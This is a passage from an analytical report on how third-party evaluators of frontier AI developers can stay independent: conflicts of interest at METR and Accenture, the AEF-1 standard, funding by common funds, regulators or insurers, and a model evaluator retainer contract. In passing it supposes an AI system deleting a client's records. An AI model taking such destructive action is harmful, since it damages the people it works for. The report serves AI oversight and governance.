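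A reader can tell an incomplete report from a biased one by imagining that the developer had handed over every record and made every employee available. Doubts that this would remove are about scope, and any that would remain are about the evaluator's independence. The four cases below show different ways that one problem can occur without the other.

### A paid evaluator that can widen its scope

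Suppose a developer pays an evaluator in January and lets it examine any model, record or employee it considers relevant. In June the evaluator sees a strange pattern in one training run and follows it into two others that weren't in the original plan. Readers of the evaluator's report have little reason to fear that the developer hid something. But the evaluator still faces a self-interest threat: it would like to be rehired, so it may describe the problem too gently.

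The form of payment also affects how the evaluator uses its freedom. If investigating the pattern takes 200 hours at $400 an hour, an evaluator that bills hourly earns another $80,000 and might exaggerate how suspicious the pattern looks. An evaluator on a fixed fee earns nothing extra and might decide that the pattern is a coincidence. This evaluator's report could be thorough but biased, whereas a narrow scope produces an incomplete report without that bias.

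No developer has published an agreement that combines a fee with this much freedom. METR's planned work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run gives it similar freedom within that run, but METR takes no fee.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

METR, an evaluator working at Anthropic, charges nothing but can lose its access. Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company, and rejected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't opt out of their oversight, whereas Anthropic can remove METR's staff if they "don't play nice".

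Gyges's most serious objection was about friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought this understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw.

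Gyges pointed out that the free tokens METR accepts are the companies' main product and are worth millions of dollars, even though METR would never sell them. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR was spun out. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof.

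METR says its income comes from donations, except for a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Besides refusing company money, it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

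METR's ban on employees' donations doesn't cover an investor's money that has passed through two other organisations, so it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If the $10 million was part of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August, it made up about 14%. Accountants might worry about a client that supplied that share of their fees. But Coefficient Giving isn't Anthropic, and the grant could bias METR only if the funder wanted a favourable report and METR knew it. The grant seems a much weaker threat to independence than Anthropic's direct control over METR's access and some of its tokens.

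METR's personal ties extend to OpenAI too. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The timing matters because, under the accountants' code, someone whose spouse was a director of the client during the audit could not stay on the audit team. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former developer staff are well suited to the work. That explains why the ties exist and may be a reason to tolerate them while there are so few alternatives, but an evaluator may still be reluctant to embarrass a friend.

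Gyges also argued that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company that employs thousands. This is a strong objection, but it concerns how much METR can cover rather than whether it is honest, since six evaluators with no friends at Anthropic would miss just as much.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the factor of two is some evidence that it can resist pressure, but less than it seems. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. A finding that the research was speeding up therefore supported his public argument. A better test would be a finding Anthropic's leaders badly wanted to keep secret, and outsiders may not learn whether METR has faced that test.

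METR faces an intimidation threat because Anthropic can revoke its access, a familiarity threat because of the friendships, and a smaller self-interest threat because of the tokens. Gyges is right that this arrangement is very different from bank supervision. But nobody has shown that these ties changed METR's conclusions about Anthropic, and METR never claimed a regulator's powers. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Such a review would tell readers more about the embedded team than either side's general statements.

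Giving METR a wider scope would not remove any of these threats, and more access might strengthen them because METR would have more to lose. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi more broadly that the companies' voluntary measures were good but depended too much on the companies' goodwill.

### A team that reports to the developer's researchers

Suppose a developer keeps an outside team on retainer to find faults in its training runs. The team writes mainly for the researchers who will fix those faults, and the same researchers choose the scope and may change it every week. Goodfire's pilot at OpenAI is partly like this, although its payment terms are undisclosed.

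This team has less reason to flatter its client than an evaluator whose report will reassure the public. The researchers want the truth, at least about what they asked the team to examine, because if the team misses a fault, they will waste computing time on a bad model and may blame the team. The narrow scope does little harm because the researchers who read the report set the scope and know what it leaves out.

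The situation changes when the developer cites the same work as evidence that its models are safe. The public didn't choose the scope and may not know what it was. The researchers, who wanted to find faults in March, may want a clean report by June. If the team helped repair the training run in between, it also faces a self-review threat. An evaluator can therefore be independent enough for its client but not for the public, without changing how it works.

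An auditor that serves the developer can still have some independence. Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors get theirs by reporting directly to the board, so they can criticise managers without those managers suppressing the findings. Companies can outsource some or all of their internal auditing. A retained team that reported to the board could be fairly independent of the researchers, but not of the company. Gomez and colleagues add that keeping some or all of the auditors in-house reduces the security risk but may raise more doubts about their independence than outsourcing does.

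### An evaluator that is also a customer

Accenture will have access comparable to an Anthropic employee's, so the scope of its work could be very wide. Its independence is much easier to doubt, because Anthropic has been one of Accenture's "select strategic partners" since December 2025. TechInformed reported that the Accenture staff trained on Claude would include engineers who build it directly into clients' systems.

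All five threats could apply to Accenture. It sells services based on Claude, so it benefits if Claude has a good safety record (self-interest). It recommends Claude to clients (advocacy). If its evaluators examined how businesses use Claude, they might have to assess systems their own colleagues had installed (self-review). Its staff work closely with Anthropic's (familiarity), and Anthropic could put pressure on it by threatening to end the partnership (intimidation).

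Under the accountants' 2012 code, ordinary purchases from a client at market prices generally create no threat to independence, although very large ones can. Accenture's use of Claude Code might therefore be acceptable by itself. Marketing a client's products, however, is a close business relationship, and no safeguard is enough unless the relationship is insignificant to both companies and any financial interest is immaterial. An accounting firm with a business group devoted to a client's technology would almost certainly have to give up the audit or the group. Accenture's evaluations are not financial audits, so the code doesn't bind it here.

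An evaluator with customers of its own has some advantages. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. Accenture also has a reason to look hard for problems, since a client whose records Claude deleted would probably blame the company that installed it. But Accenture has much less reason to publish those problems than to have Anthropic fix them quietly, particularly while it is trying to sell Claude to the people who would read the report.

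## Which terms and funding arrangements would protect a reserved auditor's independence?

A contract can stop a developer from punishing its evaluator during the retainer, but it can't oblige the developer to renew it. To remove the threat of non-renewal, someone else has to choose or pay the evaluator, and each way of arranging this tends to make the work slower, less expert or more political. The contract is still the best place to start, because two parties can agree on it soon, while most of the alternatives need a law or the cooperation of several rival companies.

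### Terms for the money

If neither side can cancel a 12-month retainer early, the developer can't respond to a harsh draft by ending the work. The contract has to guarantee access as well as payment, or the developer could pay the whole fee and close the evaluator's accounts. It also needs an exception for serious security breaches, but a developer could abuse that exception. The theft of METR's account key in March, for example, would have made a convenient pretext. An outside arbitrator should therefore decide whether a breach justifies ending the contract, and the evaluator should be able to keep working under tighter controls until the arbitrator decides.

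A developer can still punish a harsh report by declining to renew the contract when a fixed period ends. In the earlier example, prepaying for one year reduced the evaluator's expected loss from a harsh report only from $6.1 million to $5.2 million, because most of the money was in later renewals. Banning renewal talks until the evaluator publishes its report would stop the developer from using a new contract as an inducement during the work. Banning renewal would remove the threat of non-renewal, but the developer would lose a team that had just learned how its systems work.

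Fees that don't depend on the results address the more obvious threat, that a developer will pay for favorable findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would forbid evaluators to accept any payment or reward contingent on their findings. A developer could still withhold payment for a harsh report if the contract made the fee due only when the developer "accepts" the final version. Payment should therefore be due when the evaluator submits the report, whether or not the developer likes it.

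The developer could also reward the evaluator through a different contract. To prevent this, the letter would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture's partnership to sell Claude appears not to meet that condition.

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party, such as a bank, holds the developer's money and pays the evaluator when agreed events occur. The developer then can't stop paying halfway through, and it doesn't lose everything if the evaluator goes bankrupt. But as with a lawyer's trust account, the evaluator can't use the money to hire anyone while it is being held. The developer could solve this by paying the availability fee directly in January and putting only the price of the testing hours into escrow. To prevent the developer from blocking payments with baseless complaints, the bank should pay on the evaluator's signed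 timesheets unless an arbitrator tells it not to.

Refunding unused hours would reward a developer for stopping early, so the contract can instead let the evaluator use them for more tests of the same developer.

### Who directs the hours?

It is harder for a developer to steer an evaluator away from a flaw if the evaluator decides how to use some of its hours. How much this helps depends on the share of hours the evaluator controls.

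In the earlier example, 30% of models had a serious flaw, and auditors found 80% of the flaws within their scope. Suppose the developer always steers the audit hours it controls away from the flaw, while the evaluator picks its targets at random. Assume also that the evaluator's share of the hours equals the share of possible flaw locations it can examine. The results are then as follows.

| Evaluator's share of the hours | Flaws found, out of 300 | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
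|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30% |
| 20% | 48 | 26% |
| 40% | 96 | 23% |
| 60% | 144 | 18% |
| 100% | 240 | 8% |

A token share therefore offers little protection against a developer that is hiding something. A good evaluator would do better than these figures suggest, because it would look first at whatever seemed most suspicious.

The developer can still make the evaluator's hours hard to use. For example, if the evaluator wants to examine a monitoring system, the engineers who run it may be unavailable until the contract ends. One remedy is to add any days lost this way to the end of the retainer.

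Computing credits raise the same problem. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who had authority over an evaluation's design, but not over the computing, funding and model access it needed, never achieved more than partial independence. The paper treats credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. A retainer should therefore provide irrevocable credits at the start.

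An evaluator that finds a problem also needs the right to follow it outside the original scope. A developer could get around this right by disputing what counts as a problem, much as Apollo and OpenAI are already arguing about what their agreed scope means. The evaluator should therefore decide what counts, as long as it records its reasons. The extra work should come out of hours the developer has already bought, so that the evaluator can't earn more by exaggerating an odd result.

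### Refusals, redactions and appeals

A right to publish what the developer refused helps prevent hidden limits on an audit's scope. Transluce negotiated this right for its OpenAI pilot. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract may choose not to use it, so the contract should require the evaluator to list every refusal. Publishing the list would then not single out the client for criticism.

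A developer can avoid formally refusing a request by never quite answering it, or by informally asking the evaluator to withdraw it. The contract could count a request as refused after five working days without an answer, and require the evaluator to log each request at the time it is made. The evaluator also cannot request records it doesn't know exist. The developer could reduce this problem by supplying an inventory of its models, large training runs, monitoring systems and known incidents, signed by a senior employee. The inventory could be dishonest, but a named person would then have made a specific false statement, which is much riskier than keeping quiet.

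Limits on redaction stop a developer from removing findings because they are embarrassing. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only a time-limited process to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. These categories are narrower than Anthropic's right to redact METR's November study, but they might not have changed the result much, because Anthropic could plausibly have called most of what it removed intellectual property.

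A better safeguard would be to have a second reader check the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. A reader with that access could publish one sentence saying whether the redactions were justified and whether the conclusions followed from the hidden evidence. That statement would reveal very little of the developer's confidential information.

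Letting the auditor appeal to an independent board committee keeps the managers being audited from settling disputes about the audit. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play a similar role. The developer can still undermine an appeal by letting the committee take months to decide it or by filling the committee with loyal directors. A deadline would address the delay, and publishing the committee's decisions would at least make excessive loyalty visible.

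Winning an appeal also achieves little if the developer ignores the report. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a response stating which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan for doing so, and to report on their progress. They propose eventually escalating serious concerns to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to address them.

The public is not a party to the contract, which weakens all these terms. If the developer and evaluator both want to drop the duty to list refusals, they can quickly amend the contract, and no reader of the report can sue to enforce that duty. Both parties should therefore publish the contract and any amendments, so that readers can see, for example, that a clause was removed a month before the tests.

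### AEF-1

Evaluators already have a common format for disclosing some of their working conditions. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. It applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation could meet it in one evaluation but not the next. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early.

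As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 requires four things for a credible independent evaluation:

- enough technical access, meaning at least open-ended queries to the model and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing for exploratory and repeated tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control by the evaluator over scope, methods and the presentation of results

The developer also must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A retainer that let the developer choose every test would probably fail the condition on scope, regardless of the fee.

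Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the rules on conflicts have serious gaps. One item on the checklist is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator might not have mentioned the talks.

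Medical journals have for years asked about past as well as present conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AI evaluators could adopt that rule almost word for word.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any equity the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has a pilot at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations use a sensible compromise on the panels that write their medical guidelines, where a panellist with ties to a company whose drug competes with the one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on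 the recommendation. An evaluator with a similar tie could help run tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

Bak-Coleman is right about the specific questions, but AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which ought to cover a pending job offer. For a retained evaluator, the more important limit is that disclosure doesn't remove pressure. As Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 can't address the developer's power over future access, so an evaluator could complete the checklist perfectly and still worry about being invited back.

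Evaluators also wrote the standard and fill in the checklist themselves. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that taking payment from clients will always make auditors seem less impartial, and that accreditors need to oversee auditors and enforce the rules. No accreditor does this for AI evaluators yet.

### What financial auditing adds

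In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of a listed company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors, which also sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work. An AI developer could have the same kind of committee sign the retainer and decide whether to renew it. Then neither the finance director nor the head of the team that wants to release the model could threaten to dismiss the evaluator.

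The White House accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its target date for an independent board committee to meet, which is the wrong order. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, as OpenAI does, its managers will probably choose the auditor. The committee could partly correct this by reviewing the auditor's contract at its first meeting.

Accountants also limit how long a firm can depend heavily on one client. Under the current international code, if a listed company supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm has to consider having an outside accountant review its work. After five such years it normally has to resign. This approach suits AI evaluation better than a simple cap, because if an evaluator had six equal clients, each would supply more than 15% of its fees. A second evaluator could check the first one's reports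 while the first looked for other customers. However, this would increase demand for the same scarce specialists and give more people access to the developer's secrets.

Accountants may not charge contingent fees, which depend on the outcome, for audits. AI evaluators can easily adopt this ban, and the AI Evaluator Forum already wants them to. The ban doesn't stop an auditor from hoping for more work, so Sarbanes-Oxley also prohibits auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts. An equivalent rule for AI evaluators would forbid them from selling repairs or advice to a developer they examine. The developer would then have to pay someone else to fix a fault that the evaluator already understood.

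### A common fund

In an appendix on payment models, Brundage and colleagues list several ways to stop developers from paying their own auditors. Insurers could pay, regulators could run a pool of money, business customers in high-stakes sectors could contribute, or an industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from developers. The field could also combine these methods. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than the developer to want an accurate answer. They don't recommend a specific model because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

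*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most specific voluntary proposal. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The paper uses spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, and six companies together would contribute $60 million to $300 million. METR expects a two-month alignment assessment to cost over $10 million, so the lower contribution would pay for at most one such assessment per company and leave nothing for assessing biological risks or cybersecurity.

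If six developers contributed equally, one that left the fund because an evaluator had angered it would take away a sixth of the fund's income, and that evaluator might lose nothing. But if all six prefer gentle reports, pooling their money doesn't change that, so control of the fund matters as much as its size. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with input from industry and civil society.

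*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. A law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance, and neither developers nor evaluators would have any role in governing the fund's administrator. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the work. A committee would judge the plans on technical quality, security and staffing, and compare prices only among those that were good enough. A developer could object to its assigned evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

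This plan would protect evaluators better than the voluntary fund, because no developer could threaten to leave. But it needs a legislature to act, while the voluntary fund could start as soon as a few companies agreed. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, shows the risk of relying on a company's goodwill. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into an irrevocable trust, and it can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. But the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, so the trust, like the irrevocable five-year retainer, only delays the point at which the company can threaten to stop paying.

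A fund would also be slow. If a developer finishes a model on 1 June and the competition for the work takes eight weeks, the winner can't start until 27 July, when the model may already be on sale. The fund could avoid this delay by paying several evaluators a retainer to stay available and assigning one when a model arrived, much as the EU does with its cybersecurity reserve. It could then have the most dangerous model evaluated first, whichever company had made it. This seems the best use of a retainer in AI evaluation, because it keeps the advantage of reserved staff and the developer no longer pays or chooses the evaluator.

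Koivula and Tlaie support rotating evaluators to prevent dependence, but rotation loses expertise, because a new team would have to relearn systems that the old one understood. The fund could have the teams overlap for a few weeks, though it would then be paying two teams at once. Random assignment, one of the changes in the successful Gujarat experiment, would be harder here than among firms that all measure smoke, because an expert on viruses can't replace an expert on deception. The fund could still choose at random among the evaluators qualified for a particular job.

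*Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes a protected reserve for repeating tests, retesting repairs and investigating incidents. Neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto this work. A cover-up would be much riskier for an evaluator that knew another team might repeat its tests.

Several groups want the fund to do more than hand out money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to provide accreditation, funding and independence. That would be simpler to set up, but an evaluator that offended the institution could lose both its licence and its income. Having separate bodies handle accreditation and funding seems safer, even if it means more administration.

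### Governments, regulators and monitors

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's money, and a legislature can give it a legal right of access. The evaluator can also employ people with the security clearance to test for nuclear and other secret risks. But it has to compete with developers for the same small pool of specialists, often under public-sector pay limits, so it may hire slowly or lose its best people as they become useful.

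Governments also change their minds about what to examine. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Voters may reasonably want ministers to set such priorities, but researchers can't easily continue work on a subject the government has dropped. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or buys their products, may also prefer not to embarrass them. *Key Institutional Considerations* therefore suggests it may be wise to shield the body overseeing evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps.

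The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, divides control between two funders with different interests, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. Separate committees handle and review the research, both independently of the funders. An AI version could get half its money from developers and half from government, so that neither could close it alone. It would probably be better at long studies than at testing a model two weeks before release.

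A regulator can choose the examiner and still make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a bank or other financial firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. In American criminal settlements, prosecutors often choose a monitor from a few candidates nominated by the company, and some monitors also need a court's approval. Payment by the company threatens independence less if the regulator or court decides who is appointed, what the work covers and when it ends.

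Using monitors could start without a large new budget, but authorities mostly use them after something has gone wrong. An AI regulator would need the power to order a review before a disaster, and a clear threshold for using it. Many monitors are lawyers or accountants, who may need outside specialists to help them understand a training run. A monitor paid by the hour also has a reason to prolong the work, so the regulator should approve the budget as well as the choice of monitor.

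### Insurers and customers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose organisations now check cars and many other products. An AI insurer could require an outside evaluation before selling a policy, or charge developers less if they had one. The insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to hire an evaluator who finds problems.

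An insurer's financial interest in the risk stops at the limit of the policy. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $50 billion, the developer's policy pays up to $500 million, and a $10 million assessment would reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The assessment is worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the insurer, so the insurer would not buy it. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risk is difficult to insure because it is systemic and global, and they want stronger liability laws. Such laws help only as far as the developer or its insurer can pay.

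An insurer might also keep the results to itself, because it needs them to set a price and gains little by sharing them with competitors. And it would concentrate on harms that lead to successful claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. For instance, addiction to a chatbot might do a lot of damage but lead to few claims that an insurer has to pay.

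Customers bear more of the harm directly. A hospital that pays for an evaluation wants to know whether the model is safe for its patients, and can refuse to buy the model if it isn't. But once one hospital has paid and published the report, every other hospital can read it for free, so each would prefer someone else to pay. A small levy on all high-stakes users would solve this, though it would be hard to collect from people who download an open model. Customers also can't easily force a developer to open its internal systems, so they would learn more about the product than about how the company uses its most advanced models.

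### A model 12-month retainer

Until a common fund exists, a developer that wants to reserve an evaluator could use the following terms. The developer pays $1 million, made up of a $200,000 availability fee and $800,000 for 2,000 hours of work at $400 an hour. It directs 1,200 of those hours, and the evaluator directs the other 800, or 40%. In the earlier example, if the developer steered all its hours away from a flaw, a clean report would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 23%. Readers would benefit if the evaluator directed a larger share, but the developer also has to be willing to sign the contract.

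If a team of five costs $1.5 million a year, as estimated earlier, the availability fee pays for two-thirds of one person. Three clients on the same terms would pay for two extra people. The evaluator would need an annual income of about $6.7 million to keep this contract below 15% of the total.

The developer also supplies $4 million of computing credits. At METR's reported rate, that is enough for the 60 working days in the contract's two reserved periods, though not for a full alignment assessment.

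| Term | Model provision |
|---|---|
| Appointment | A committee of independent directors signs the contract, supervises it and decides on renewal. |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027. Neither side may cancel, unless an arbitrator finds a serious breach. Days without the promised access extend the period. |
| Availability fee | $200,000, non-refundable, due on signing. The evaluator reserves three people for two six-week periods. If a release moves, the developer may move one period with 60 days' notice. |
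| Developer-directed hours | 1,200 hours, $480,000. The developer chooses the questions and the evaluator chooses the methods. The report identifies these tests as the developer's choice. |
| Evaluator-directed hours | 800 hours, $320,000. The evaluator may examine any model, record or system in the inventory and speak to any relevant employee. It may use 200 of these hours at 48 hours' notice. |
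| Wider scope | After finding a problem, the evaluator may also redirect up to 300 of the developer's hours to it. It records its reasons and earns nothing extra. |
| Unused hours | Any hours the developer has not assigned by 30 September pass to the evaluator. The developer gets no refund and can't exchange them for advice or repairs. |
| Payment | The developer puts $800,000 in escrow on signing. The escrow agent pays monthly on signed timesheets. No payment depends on findings, approval of the report or a model's release. |
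| Computing | The developer provides $4 million of credits on signing and can't withdraw them. |
| Inventory and requests | Within ten working days, a senior employee signs a list of models, large training runs, monitoring systems and known incidents. A request without an answer after five working days counts as refused. |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes its report within 60 days of finishing. It must list refused requests and say how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions. The developer has no veto. |
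| Redaction | The developer has ten working days to request redactions, only to protect trade secrets, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. |
| Appeals | Either side may go directly to the committee, which decides within ten working days and publishes its decision. The committee receives the unredacted report. |
| Evaluator's exit | If refusals make a useful conclusion impossible, the evaluator may stop, explain why in public and keep the availability fee and all payments for work done. |
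| Conflicts of interest | Evaluation staff hold no shares in the developer. They disclose relevant jobs, consulting, job talks and family ties from the past four years. The evaluator does no other business with the developer during the contract or for a year afterwards. |
| Legal protection | The developer may not sue over honest findings or reasonable test methods. |
| Renewal | Neither side discusses renewal until the report is public. After three consecutive contracts, the developer must use a different evaluator for at least a year. |
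| Disclosure | Both sides publish the contract, the fees and any amendments within five working days. |
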